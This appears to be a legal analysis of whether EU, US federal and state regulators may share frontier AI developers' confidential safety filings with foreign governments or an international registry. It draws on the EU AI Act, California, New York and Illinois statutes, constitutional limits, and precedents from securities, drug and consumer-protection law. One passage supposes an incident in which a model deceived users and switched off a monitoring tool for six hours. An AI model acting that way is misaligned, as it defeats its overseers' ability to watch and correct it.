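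The courts let the Commission presume that releasing some kinds of file, including those on cartels and state aid, would do harm, without examining every document. No court seems to have decided whether this presumption covers AI Act files. In a 2020 case about a drug trial report, the Court of Justice refused to recognize a general presumption and upheld the release of most of the report, because the company had not shown specifically how releasing each part would harm it. Larkmoor should therefore justify its confidentiality claims line by line.

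A confidential transfer to Washington would not make the filing public in Europe, and the Commission could refuse a journalist's request on the same grounds as before. The regulation also covers documents the EU receives from abroad, so if the Commerce Department sent a filing to the AI Office, a European journalist could request it. The Commission would probably refuse to protect international relations, a ground that has no public-interest override and that courts review lightly.

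### The conditions in paragraph 5

| Condition | US federal agency | California Office of Emergency Services | Registry secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange is necessary | Yes for a shared incident; less clear for routine notices | Similar | Hard to show for routine entries |
| It is consistent with international and trade agreements | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| The recipient is a regulatory authority of a third country | Yes for an agency that regulates; doubtful for CAISI | Arguable | Probably not |
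| A confidentiality arrangement exists | No public one known | No public one known | No public one known |
| The arrangement guarantees adequate confidentiality | Achievable | Uncertain | Depends on its founding treaty |

Paragraph 5 does not state what the exchange must be necessary for. The natural reading is that it must be necessary for applying the AI Act, and EU courts usually ask whether a less intrusive step would be enough. Sharing information about an incident that affected both American and European users would easily meet that test. For a routine training notice, Larkmoor could object that the US agency should ask the company for a copy, and the Commission could reply that no American law obliges Larkmoor to provide one. For a registry, the Commission would have to show that sending entries helps it supervise models in the EU, perhaps by revealing a training run that a company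 had split between countries.

The condition on international and trade agreements is probably the easiest to meet. World Trade Organization rules on trade secrets do not prevent regulators from exchanging information in confidence. Some of the EU's digital trade agreements limit governments' power to demand source code, but they generally make exceptions for regulators, and the sample filing contains no code.

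The Act also does not define adequate confidentiality. In data protection law, the Court of Justice has interpreted "adequate" protection in another country to mean protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. If the Commission applied that test here, it would look for an enforceable duty of secrecy, limits on use and onward transfer, and a legal ground for refusing public records requests.

### A US federal agency

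The Bureau of Industry and Security is clearly a regulatory authority because it regulates exports, though AI safety is not its main subject. CAISI would be a more useful recipient but fits the wording less well. It is part of NIST, which describes itself as a non-regulatory agency, and it cannot order companies to do anything. The British AI Security Institute fits the wording less well for similar reasons. A court might accept a testing body that carries out its government's AI oversight as a regulatory authority, because paragraph 5 is about cooperation between supervisors and the institutes do much of the supervising. But signing the arrangement with the Commerce Department as a whole would be safer.

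The Trade Secrets Act would bind the American officials who received the file to confidentiality. The file might still be released under public records law, because the exemption for business information may not cover an incident report. Officials could avoid this by classifying the report. American rules let them classify information that a foreign government or an international organization of governments supplied in confidence, and its unauthorized release is presumed to damage national security. Classified records are exempt from public records requests, but civilian testers without security clearance would be unable to read the report.

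### A California office

The phrase "regulatory authorities of third countries" can be read to include California's, because it is not limited to national or central authorities and a state office belongs to the United States as much as a federal one does. California also has a binding law on frontier AI, while the federal government has mostly voluntary arrangements. If the aim is to let the AI Office work with its counterparts, excluding California would leave out one of the few it has.

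However, the phrase more naturally means an authority that acts for the country, and EU courts tend to read exceptions to secrecy narrowly. The Office of Emergency Services also does little regulating, since it receives reports while the state's Attorney General enforces the law. The Attorney General is therefore the stronger candidate.

The article's wording is also ambiguous. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators of third countries "with which" it has a confidentiality arrangement, and "which" could refer to the regulators or to the countries. If it refers to the countries, California might need the United States to conclude the arrangement, but if it refers to the regulators, the state could try to sign its own. The US Constitution forbids states to make agreements with foreign powers without Congress's consent, but courts apply that ban mainly to agreements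 that threaten federal authority. In 2020 a federal judge relied on that approach to uphold California's agreement with Quebec on trading carbon permits. Courts might also uphold a modest confidentiality arrangement, though a hostile administration could sue, as one did over the Quebec agreement.

The wording probably covers a state regulator, but adequate confidentiality may be harder to achieve. California exempts the incident reports it collects under its own AI law from public records requests. That exemption would not cover a file from the EU, so the state would need another ground for refusing to release it.

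### An international registry

The case for the registry depends on paragraph 5's reference to "multilateral" confidentiality arrangements. If the AI regulators of ten countries signed such an arrangement and hired a secretariat to run their shared database, the Commission could say that it was sending Larkmoor's notice to the ten regulators and that the secretariat was only their contractor. This fits the wording reasonably well, but every regulator with access would need to be a party and offer adequate protection. One member with weak secrecy laws could stop the Commission from sharing with the whole group, unless the database let the Commission choose who saw each entry.

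Paragraph 5 is much harder to apply to a secretariat that receives filings in its own right, because the secretariat belongs to no third country and might not regulate anyone. Article 2(4), on law enforcement cooperation, mentions both public authorities in third countries and international organizations, so the drafters knew how to include international organizations and did not do so in paragraph 5. The Commission might favor a broad reading, but a company would have a good chance of defeating it in court.

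The question may soon matter in practice. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU has backed an initiative led by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety. If the EU joined such a body by treaty, the treaty could supply the missing permission, because treaties that the EU concludes bind its institutions and take precedence over ordinary EU laws such as the AI Act. They do not take precedence over Article 339, so the treaty would still have to impose real secrecy on the body and its members.

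A registry can use public information without a legal gateway. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of the models that pose systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The registry could copy model names from this list, but the list is unlikely to reveal much about a training run in progress.

### Who may conclude an arrangement

The Council, where the member states' governments vote, must normally approve a legally binding agreement. Under Article 218 TFEU, it authorizes the negotiations and concludes the agreement, often with the European Parliament's consent. In 1991 the Commission signed a binding cooperation agreement on competition law with the United States without the Council's approval. France sued, and in 1994 the Court of Justice held that the Commission had no power to conclude the agreement.

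The Commission has more freedom with nonbinding arrangements, within limits. In 2004 the court let it keep nonbinding guidelines on regulatory cooperation with the United States, but warned that the Commission does not have the power to adopt a text just because the text is nonbinding. In 2016 the court annulled the Commission's decision to sign a nonbinding memorandum with Switzerland on Swiss payments to newer member states, because the Council had not approved the final text.

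Paragraph 5 helps the Commission by naming it as a party to confidentiality arrangements. A technical arrangement on handling files would probably be within its powers. An arrangement that committed the EU to supplying a registry would look more like a policy decision, and the Commission would be unwise to sign it without the Council. Paragraph 5 also requires the arrangement to "guarantee" confidentiality, which a nonbinding text can only promise. The best answer is that binding secrecy laws in the recipient's country can provide the guarantee, while the arrangement records how officials will apply them. EU medicines regulators already work with foreign counterparts in roughly this way.

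Member states can also conclude arrangements, but they have less to share because the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise developers of general-purpose models. The AI Office is not a separate legal body, so the Commission would have to sign any arrangement on its behalf.

### Whether an arrangement exists

No arrangement under paragraph 5 seems to be public, but one could exist, since the Act does not require publication. The 2007 security agreement between the EU and the United States could cover a classified Commission file, such as detailed results from biological-weapons tests. An ordinary training notice would rarely qualify, because EU classification protects the interests of the EU and its member states, not those of companies.

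The closest published text may be the EU's 2024 arrangement with Singapore. Connected Automated Driving's *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024) describes it as linking the AI Office with Singapore's AI Safety Institute and providing for information exchange, joint testing and research. *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety*, from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, lists sharing expertise among its aims. Sharing expertise is very different from sharing a company's filing, and the published descriptions do not mention a guarantee of confidentiality. The Singaporean institute is also based at a university, so it would have trouble qualifying as a regulatory authority, although the country's media and technology regulator takes part in the arrangement.

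The two sides have since reaffirmed their willingness to carry out the arrangement and intend to explore exchanges on evaluating language models, including publicly funded European and Southeast Asian ones, according to the *Joint Statement of the Second Meeting* from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information. The EU has many other AI partnerships. *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* (Blablová, Němečková and colleagues, 2026) maps the EU's cooperation with 12 countries on infrastructure, research, business and government agreements. Partners can do most of that work, including joint tests of models that a developer supplies to both sides, without sharing the AI Office's confidential files.

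## State filings in California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, only state law now requires frontier developers to file safety information with a government. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. Legislators in New York and Illinois copied much of California's wording, but the three laws differ on who may see a filing. None of them names a foreign government as a recipient, and only New York's wording might be loose enough to include one.

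### What each statute covers

California's reporting rules are in section 22757.13 of its Business and Professions Code, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reprints. New York's are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422. Reporting* (2026), and Illinois's are in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted version of SB 315.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
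|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months |
| Other filings | Employees' reports of dangers or violations | Ownership statement every two years | Ownership statement every year; redacted audit report every year from 2028; employees' reports |
| Exempt from public records requests | Incident reports, summaries, employees' reports | Incident reports, summaries | Incident reports, summaries, unredacted audit reports, auditors' papers, employees' reports |
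| Who may receive incident reports | Legislature, Governor, federal government, "appropriate state agencies" | "Other governmental entities" | Same list as California |
| Who may receive the summaries | Nobody named | "Other governmental entities" | Nobody named |
| Who may receive employees' reports | Same list as for incident reports | No such filing | Nobody named |
| Trade secrets and national security | Officials must "strongly consider" the risks | Officials may consider the risks | Officials must "strongly consider" the risks |

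Larkmoor's report on its January incident might fill only a page. On California's form, a developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened and whether it involved internal use of the model. Larkmoor could also argue that it need not report the incident at all. Deception by a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", and switching off one monitoring tool for six hours might not meet that test.

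The Illinois exemption for employees' reports has a drafting error. It covers reports made "under Section 30", which is about how the Act relates to other laws, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20. A court would probably correct the error, but until the legislature does, an employee who reports a danger has slightly less assurance that the report will stay private.

Foreign governments can read some of the information without a legal gateway because the states or the companies publish it. New York and Illinois will each publish a list of the large developers that have filed ownership statements. Companies will post their Illinois audit reports on their websites after removing trade secrets and security details. Each state must also give its legislature an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. California's first report is due on January 1, 2027, according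 to *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may have to leave out a great deal to keep those reports anonymous.

In an emergency, a developer might have to tell a foreign authority directly. All three laws require a developer to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury to an appropriate authority within 24 hours, and that authority doesn't have to be American. If a developer's model were disrupting a hospital in Leeds, the British police would be an obvious authority to tell. No state official would need permission to share the information, because the developer would be sending its own.

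### Whether California's list excludes everyone else

California's Office of Emergency Services "may transmit" an incident report to four kinds of recipient, all of them American. If the British AI Security Institute asked for Larkmoor's report, it would not fit any of the four.

The argument for sending it anyway is that nothing in the section forbids it. The list doesn't include the word "only", and the section sets no penalty for a transfer to someone else. The records exemption doesn't prohibit disclosure, and the federal Trade Secrets Act doesn't bind state officials. On this reading, the list is there to assure officials that they may share with the named recipients and to identify the risks to weigh first. Other transfers would depend on the office's general powers.

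The argument against the permissive reading is stronger. When a legislature names some recipients, courts usually infer that it meant to exclude others, and this list would have little purpose if the office could send reports to anybody. State agencies also have only the powers that the law gives them, and an emergency services office would have difficulty finding a general power to give company information to foreign governments. The permissive reading also allows too much, since the office could send the report to the Chinese government as readily as to the British government, provided officials had carefully considered national security.

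Courts drop the inference when a list looks like a set of examples, but this list doesn't, because it has no "including" or "such as". The inference is even stronger in Illinois, where legislators kept California's list when they could have borrowed New York's broader phrase.

The summaries of risk from internal use are even harder to share. The transmission clauses in California and Illinois don't mention them, and officials must limit access to "personnel with a specific need to know". If the lists in those clauses are exclusive, neither state can send a summary even to the federal government. The access rule probably doesn't authorize foreign transfers either, since legislators would be unlikely to put that permission in a rule about guarding files. But neither law specifies whose personnel it means, so one could argue that the term includes a federal or British tester who needs the information.

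### Whether New York's phrase includes foreign governments

New York's office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, may send incident reports and summaries to "other governmental entities at their discretion". The reporting section doesn't define the phrase, but in ordinary English it covers a foreign regulator, and the wording looks deliberate. Gluck notes that the final amendments brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law, so the drafters presumably knew of California's list when they wrote something broader. They also told the office to consider the need to coordinate with "other governmental agencies or other entities". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the bill that made those amendments, gives transparency and "collective safety" as its aims, which slightly supports the broad reading.

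Other parts of the Act suggest that it means American recipients. The only recipient it names is the state attorney general. The same clause exempts from New York's public records law any report that the office transmits, a protection that matters mainly when the recipient is a New York agency. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) also requires each large developer to name a contact for inquiries from the office "or other governmental entities". If the phrase included foreign governments, Larkmoor's contact would have to accept inquiries from any of them. A court might also doubt that legislators meant to let a state financial regulator send AI secrets abroad without requiring it to consider national security.

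None of these points is decisive. An exemption can protect New York copies without implying that every recipient is in New York, and a contact who must receive an inquiry may not have to answer it. The wording allows a transfer to the British institute, but the context leaves it unclear whether legislators intended one. An international secretariat is a harder case because it belongs to no government.

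The office could improve its position by defining the phrase in a regulation. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) lets it make rules to implement the Act and includes "sharing plans and protocols" among the subjects it may consider. Courts would still decide for themselves whether the definition fitted the statute, but a public rulemaking would give developers notice before they filed.

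The same power lets the office consider new reporting requirements, which might include a training run's start date and chip count. But the Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and Larkmoor will train its new model in Ohio. Until the model is released, the training run might fall outside the Act unless staff in New York worked on it. The gateway is also limited to incident reports and summaries, so the office would have no express permission to share a training notice with anyone.

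### When sharing makes a Californian filing public

If a California agency sends Larkmoor's report abroad, it may have to release the report to the public too. An agency that discloses an exempt record to "a member of the public" waives the exemption (Counsel Stack, *California § 7921.505*). The California Public Records Act defines a member of the public as any person except federal, state and local officials doing their jobs, so a British official appears to qualify.

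The waiver rule has an exception for a "governmental agency" that agrees to treat the material as confidential. The head of the agency must authorize in writing everyone who sees the information, and the agency may use it only for purposes consistent with existing law.

The exception probably covers foreign agencies. It isn't limited to federal, state or local ones, and American officials already fall outside the definition of the public, so the exception would add almost nothing if it covered only them. The counterargument is that legislators often add exceptions out of caution, and those who wrote this one were probably thinking of American agencies. The cost of being wrong is high. If a court found a waiver, one of Larkmoor's rivals could request the report the next day. (California's Supreme Court held in 2016 that an accidental release is not a waiver, so the danger is in deliberate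 transfers.)

Disclosure to a registry would be harder to fit within the exception than disclosure to a single foreign institute. The registry's secretariat might not be a governmental agency, and officials in every member state might read its entries without written authorization from the secretariat's head. Section 7921.505 has another exception, for disclosures within the scope of a statute that limits them to certain purposes. That exception would help if California amended SB 53 to allow foreign transfers for stated purposes, but it doesn't cover transfers that SB 53 doesn't provide for.

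### The privacy agency's power to work with other countries

Counsel Stack's *California § 1798.199.40* directs the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) to cooperate with data authorities in "other states, territories, and countries", a duty the Office of Emergency Services lacks. This is further evidence that SB 53's list is exclusive, because California evidently names foreign regulators when it wants to include them. The comparison is imperfect, since voters rather than the legislature created the CPPA, through a 2020 ballot measure. But the legislature amended that section in 2024, a year before it passed SB 53, and left the duty in place.

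The agency has used this power to sign declarations with the French data protection authority (CPPA, 2024) and later with South Korea and the United Kingdom (CPPA, 2025). The *Declaration of Cooperation* with the UK's Information Commissioner's Office would be a good model for AI filings. Under it, neither side may show the other's confidential information to a third party without written consent, or use it for anything except their joint work. These duties last until five years after the declaration ends. That would be long enough to protect Larkmoor's start date, but perhaps too short to protect a description of its network security.

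The declaration also has weaknesses that an AI version would probably share. It excludes personal data, creates no binding obligations and lets either side refuse any request for any reason. Even the privacy agency might need more specific legal authority to share a company's secrets, because a duty to "cooperate" doesn't clearly allow it.

### The Compact Clause

Even if California's legislature amended SB 53 to allow filings to be shared abroad, the U.S. Constitution would limit how the state could use that power. The Compact Clause requires Congress to consent to a state's agreements with foreign powers. The problem is hard to avoid because the exception for governmental agencies in California's waiver rule applies only if the recipient agrees to keep the material confidential. Read literally, the clause would require Congress to approve that agreement.

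Courts don't read it literally. In the March 2020 ruling on California's carbon permit agreement with Quebec, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Memorandum and Order* (2020), the judge first looked for four typical signs of a compact:

- Each party has to act for the agreement to take effect.
- The agreement is limited to a region.
- A joint body has regulatory functions.
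- No party may change or end the arrangement alone.

The judge found none of the four signs. California had changed its carbon rules several times without asking Quebec, and the company that ran the joint auctions had no power to make policy. Even an agreement with all four signs needs Congress's consent only if it increases the states' political power in a way that may interfere with federal supremacy.

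A confidentiality declaration like the privacy agency's should pass this test, but full membership in a registry might not. If California had to supply filings to receive them from others, the agreement would depend on reciprocal action, and a secretariat that could order a pause in training would be a joint regulatory body.

The main uncertainty is whether the test applies to foreign governments. The Supreme Court developed it for agreements between American states and has never explicitly extended it. Chief Justice Taney, writing for four justices, took a stricter view in *Holmes v. Jennison* (1840), after Vermont's governor had ordered the surrender of a murder suspect to the authorities in Quebec. Taney thought that even an informal understanding with a foreign government was an agreement that needed consent. Similar reasoning applies to handing over a company's file on request, though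 that is less drastic than handing over a person.

The Supreme Court said in 1978 that Taney's opinion was "not inconsistent" with the modern test. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *California's Cap-and-Trade Agreement with Quebec* says most experts think the modern test applies to foreign agreements, and warns that a ruling against California could cast doubt on hundreds of existing agreements. A commentator on JD Supra thought the judge was right about Quebec but was not confident that the Supreme Court would agree.

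### The foreign affairs cases

A state can also violate the Constitution without making any agreement, if its law interferes with American foreign policy. In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), the Supreme Court struck down an Oregon law that restricted inheritance by people in other countries. State judges had been using it to pass judgment on communist governments. The Court did not require a conflict with any particular federal policy, because foreign affairs belong to the federal government. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court blocked a California law that required insurers to disclose policies they sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust. The law conflicted with the President's agreements with European governments to settle claims on those policies through a voluntary commission.

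*Zschernig* poses a problem for any state that wants to share filings with only some foreign governments. Before sending Larkmoor's report abroad, California would have to decide which governments can keep a secret. Accepting Britain and refusing China, though perhaps sensible, would require state officials to judge foreign legal systems, as Oregon's judges did. The state could reduce the risk by applying neutral criteria, such as whether the recipient has an enforceable secrecy law.

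*Garamendi* is closer to current AI policy. California is again compelling companies to disclose information while the President prefers voluntary arrangements. But in *Garamendi* the President had signed agreements with other countries, and Executive Order 14409 isn't an agreement with anyone. A conflict would be much easier to prove if the federal government agreed with its allies on a single channel for AI filings and California opened another.

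The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California applied these cases to the Quebec agreement in a second ruling, in July 2020. It found no conflict with a specific federal policy. Without such a conflict, the federal government could win only by showing both that California had no serious claim to be addressing a traditional state responsibility and that its program had more than an incidental effect on foreign affairs.

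California lost on the first point. The judge accepted that states may regulate pollution but found that creating an international carbon market, partly to encourage other countries to act, went beyond their usual work. California won on the second point because the federal government had no evidence that the Quebec agreement had caused harm or weakened the President's position in negotiations. The judge contrasted this with *Crosby* (2000), in which allies had protested against a Massachusetts law penalizing companies that did business with Burma, and Japan and the European Union had complained to the World Trade Organization.

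The ruling suggests that California may require AI incident reports, since protecting residents from dangerous products is a traditional state responsibility. Sending those reports to London is harder to defend on that ground, so the state would again rely on the lack of proven harm. Its case would be somewhat weaker than in 2020, because the judge gave some weight to Quebec's status as a province, and the British institute belongs to a national government. The State Department might also produce evidence that the transfers were complicating its talks on AI. No appeals court seems to have ruled on the Quebec agreement, and the district court's decisions don't bind other judges.

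### Sending a filing through the federal government

California can avoid most of these constitutional problems by giving an incident report to a federal agency, which then decides whether to send it abroad. All three state laws permit the first transfer. For Larkmoor's report, the route would work like this:

1. The Office of Emergency Services weighs the risks that SB 53 lists, then sends the report to CAISI.
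2. CAISI checks whether federal law allows it to share the report.
3. If so, CAISI sends the report to the British institute on agreed terms.

The second step may be easier than for information CAISI gets from Larkmoor. The Defense Production Act's secrecy clause would not apply, because nobody obtained the report under that Act. The strict rule on cooperative research probably wouldn't either, since it protects what a laboratory obtains from its partner company, and this report came from California. The Trade Secrets Act would still apply if the report counts as information about Larkmoor's operations. Even so, an incident report that a state forwards may face fewer legal obstacles to sharing abroad than any other American filing.

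The developer loses some protection when California sends an incident report to CAISI. California's records exemption doesn't bind a federal agency, so CAISI's copy would have only FOIA's less certain protection. The state laws also don't require the federal agency to consult the state before passing the report on. California could make consultation a condition of sending the report, and Larkmoor would be wise to ask it to.

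A foreign government that wanted a state's copy of Larkmoor's summary of internal-use risk would need the cooperation of New York's office and then of a federal agency. Larkmoor may file much the same summary in all three states, but only New York has express permission to give it to a federal agency. The need-to-know rules in California and Illinois therefore protect Larkmoor less than they seem to.

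### If developers report under a federal rule instead

Each state lets a developer meet its reporting duties by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as at least substantially equivalent. Once the developer declares that it will do so, any failure to follow the federal standard violates state law. No federal document is an obvious candidate yet, though voluntary guidance could qualify if its standards were strict enough. The White House testing framework would be a poor choice while it remains unpublished.

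The effect on a registry would depend on the state:

| | What the federal rule can replace | Does the state still get a copy? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Incident reporting and the rest of section 22757.13 | Not necessarily |
| New York | Incident reporting only | Yes, at the same time as the federal agency |
| Illinois | Duties under the whole Act, if the federal rule also requires independent audits | Not necessarily |

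If Larkmoor chose this option in California, the Office of Emergency Services might have nothing to share, and whether the report could go abroad would depend on the federal agency's confidentiality rules. Foreign governments could then deal with one national authority, which is simpler than approaching three states. But the federal rules could be stricter. If Commerce based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, the report would fall under that Act's secrecy clause, and sending it to London would require a national-defense finding. California could have forwarded the same facts to CAISI without creating that requirement.

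The secrecy clause would not cover New York's copy, because the state would receive it from Larkmoor under state law. The office could send it to any "other governmental entity", though the meaning of that phrase is unsettled. Congress could block this route by preempting the state laws, and a federal agency could block it for a particular report if the agency had authority to order the company to keep the contents secret. Otherwise, New York might be free to share a report that the federal agency holding the original could not share.

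## Laws that already let regulators share company secrets abroad

New York's phrase "other governmental entities" may or may not include a foreign regulator. Congress has written much clearer provisions for sharing other kinds of company information. Since 1990 it has allowed American regulators of securities, medicines, consumer protection and foreign investment to give confidential files to their counterparts abroad. These laws would be good models for sharing Larkmoor's incident report but weaker ones for a registry, because most allow sharing only for a particular investigation or threat.

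### Foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. If a foreign fund bought a large stake in Larkmoor, the notice to the committee might describe the planned training run.

Before 2018, the law exempted these notices from public records requests and forbade officials to make them "public", with exceptions for legal proceedings and Congress. In 1985, two federal appeals courts had read the same words strictly, holding that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could not show state attorneys general the notices that companies file before large mergers. By that reasoning, showing a notice to the British government would surely make it public too. The rulings also support a broad reading of section 705(d), which forbids disclosure as well as publication.

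In 2018 Congress let the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States share information with a "foreign governmental entity of a United States ally or partner" if the information is important to the committee's own national security work. Only the Treasury Secretary, who chairs the committee, can authorize the transfer. The Secretary may share no more than national security requires and must apply suitable confidentiality and classification rules. The law doesn't define an ally or partner, or require reciprocity or notice to the companies. A separate exception permits disclosure to third parties if the companies consent. Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act has no such exception.

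Congress also urged the Secretary to set up a formal process for exchanging information with allies, including regular meetings. The process is meant to cover trends in investment and technology as well as particular buyers, so it could become a continuing exchange. Outsiders can't tell how far it has progressed, because Treasury doesn't seem to publish a count of transfers and treats even the existence of a filing as confidential. Treasury argues that strict confidentiality encourages companies to file voluntarily. The same concern applies to the voluntary federal channels for AI, since a developer that expected its notice to reach ten governments might stop giving notice.

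Treasury's rules reward cooperation by exempting some investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain from parts of the U.S. review of foreign investment. To decide which countries qualify, Treasury considers, among other things, whether a country's own screening system helps it coordinate with the United States.

In December 2025 Congress passed a law on American investment in China and other countries of concern, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*. The law's confidentiality clause, the U.S. Code's *Exemption From Disclosure*, repeats the earlier wording on sharing with allies and partners almost exactly. It also lets the Treasury Secretary release information, for example as anonymized data, when that serves national security. According to O'Melveny, Treasury has until March 13, 2027 to write the rules, and the existing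 rules apply until then.

The existing rules make American investors report certain deals with Chinese developers whose models use more than 10^23 operations, and they ban some deals above 10^25. If the new rules keep similar thresholds, allied governments could lawfully receive confidential American filings about large Chinese AI models. An AI statute could use the same wording for American models. That wording would allow transfers to Britain but not to China, and probably not to an international secretariat, because a secretariat is not an entity of any ally.

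### Medicines

American food and drug law has long made it a crime for officials to reveal a company's secret manufacturing methods outside the government. In 1993 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) changed its regulations so that it could give other confidential business information to foreign regulators who promised in writing to keep it secret. It still needed the company's consent to share trade secrets. Inspection reports on drug factories contain many trade secrets, so the FDA blacked out parts of the reports it sent to foreign regulators.

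Congress removed this obstacle in 2012. The amended section of the U.S. Code lets the FDA share trade secrets with a foreign government under these conditions:

- The FDA Commissioner must certify that the government has the authority and "demonstrated ability" to protect trade secrets. The Commissioner can't delegate this decision.
- The government must promise in writing to keep the information secret until the company permits disclosure or the US Health Secretary declares a relevant public health emergency.
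- Inspection information may go only to a government that could obtain it by other means, and only for civil regulatory purposes.
- Other trade secrets may go only as part of an investigation, or to prompt one, when the FDA has reasonable grounds to think that a drug could well cause serious harm or death.

The condition on inspection information would suit some AI transfers well. The EU's AI Office can already demand Larkmoor's chip count if the company releases a model in Europe, so Larkmoor would have little reason to object if Washington sent the office a copy. But the condition would rule out sharing with a country that has no power over Larkmoor, however careful its officials were.

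The FDA used the new power in August 2017, when it signed a commitment with the European Commission and the European Medicines Agency. The three had exchanged some confidential information since 2003, but the commitment recognized that the EU's regulators could protect trade secrets, which allowed the FDA to send them full inspection reports. The reports let each side rely on the other's inspections instead of sending its own staff to the same factories. By July 2019 the FDA had assessed and accepted the inspectors of every EU member state. Neither side seems to publish the number of reports exchanged.

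This arrangement is the closest American precedent for routinely sharing company secrets, because regulators can share a factory's report without suspecting any wrongdoing. It also shows that a certification can cover a body made up of many states. But by 2017 the EU's regulators had decades of experience with drug company secrets. A new AI body would have no such record and would first have to build one with less sensitive material.

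The 2012 law also lets the FDA refuse public requests for drug information that a foreign government volunteered in confidence under a written agreement. The information must concern an inspection, an investigation or a drug that may cause serious harm. The agreement sets how long this protection lasts. If it gives no date, protection ends after 36 months, which may be too soon for Larkmoor's security details.

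### Securities

The Securities Exchange Act forbids staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from disclosing information in violation of the agency's own disclosure rules. In 1990 Congress added a broad provision for sharing information. As printed in the U.S. Code (2005), it lets the SEC give information it holds to persons, "both domestic and foreign", whom the agency chooses by rule. The recipient must show a need for the information and give assurances of confidentiality that satisfy the SEC.

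The SEC's list of recipients, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Access to nonpublic information*, includes any foreign government and any "political subdivision, authority, agency or instrumentality" of one. If Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act had similar wording, California's office would clearly qualify as a recipient. The list also includes the authorized agents of everyone on it, so a secretariat that ten governments had hired to run a database might qualify. The SEC could settle that question by amending its rule, without new legislation. A statute like the SEC's would solve the problem in *Chrysler*, because Congress would have contemplated the sharing and left the details to an agency rule.

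The SEC can share confidential files abroad without a treaty or standing agreement. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Delegation of authority to Director of Office of International Affairs* lets the director of the SEC's international office approve requests, but only with the agreement of the division that holds the files. An AI law could use the same check, giving officials who know why a detail is dangerous a veto over those who handle diplomacy.

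The SEC's *International Enforcement Assistance* explains that, with some exceptions, the agency can't be compelled to release records from a foreign authority if that authority has stated in good faith that publishing them would break its own law. The SEC must also have obtained the records under an approved procedure or a memorandum of understanding. The AI Office could easily make that statement about a confidential filing, because Article 78 and the EU treaties forbid its officials to publish one. An American AI agency with a similar rule could protect the filing without classifying it.

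Regulators often use this gateway. The SEC counted 483 requests for enforcement help from foreign authorities in fiscal year 2001. The following year, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) created a memorandum under which its members help each other with investigations, and 130 authorities had signed it by the end of 2024. IOSCO counts 6,359 exchanges of information in 2024 under this memorandum and a later, stronger one, up from 526 in 2006. Part of the growth came from new signatories.

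Before any applicant can sign IOSCO's memorandum, teams of regulators check whether it has the legal powers to collect, share and protect information. They will also review draft legislation on request. At the end of 2024, six members whose applications had failed were publicly committed to seeking changes in their law. In the SEC's view, the memorandum has given countries an incentive to pass the necessary legislation. A registry could likewise admit a government only after outsiders had checked its secrecy laws.

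Developers would like the securities rules less than governments would, because recipients may use the information in civil and administrative proceedings and pass it on to criminal authorities and to industry bodies with regulatory powers. That makes sense for evidence of fraud, but Larkmoor would want much tighter limits on passing on its start date.

### Consumer protection

Until the US SAFE WEB Act passed in December 2006, the FTC could give federal and state law enforcers documents it had compelled companies to produce, but it could not share those documents with foreign agencies, even those investigating the same fraud. The Act let the FTC share confidential and compelled material with foreign law enforcement agencies.

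The foreign agency doesn't need a standing agreement, but it must certify that it will keep the material confidential and use it only for law enforcement, and explain its legal authority to do so. It must also normally be investigating fraud, deception or conduct much like what the FTC polices. The Act excludes agencies of states that the US government has designated as sponsors of terrorism.

In the first three years, the FTC shared information in response to 38 requests from 14 foreign agencies (FTC 2009). By the time of a second report, it had shared information 175 times, with 43 agencies in 20 countries (FTC 2023). That is only about 11 times a year, but some of the cases were large. For example, the FTC cooperated with Canada's privacy authority over AshleyMadison.com, a dating site that had failed to protect the data of more than 36 million people.

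The Act also lets the FTC demand documents from an American company on a foreign agency's behalf. By 2023, the FTC had issued more than 140 such demands in 67 investigations. The SEC has a similar power. An equivalent for AI would let an American agency ask Larkmoor for its chip count because the British government needed it. The AI Office, by contrast, may request only what it needs for its own work under the AI Act.

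This gateway might already apply to some AI filings. If Larkmoor told customers that its model never deceived users, and the FTC obtained the January incident report while investigating that claim, the FTC could share the report with a British agency investigating the same claim, but not with the British AI Security Institute simply because the institute was interested in how models behave.

The FTC can also refuse public requests for documents that a foreign agency supplied on condition of confidentiality, but it can't withhold them from Congress or disobey a court order. Unlike the drug law, the Act sets no default time limit on this protection.

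But the whole Act is temporary. It was due to expire in 2013, and Congress has extended it twice, most recently through *Public Law 116–173* (2020), which moved the expiry date to September 30, 2027. The FTC has repeatedly asked Congress to make the Act permanent, most recently in a 2026 report covered by Cybersecurity Dive. If the Act lapses, both the power to send files abroad and the special protection for files received from abroad would end. Foreign agencies that sent documents years earlier would have to rely on the ordinary exemptions in public records law, so a registry's partners should be wary of any American promise that depends on a temporary law.

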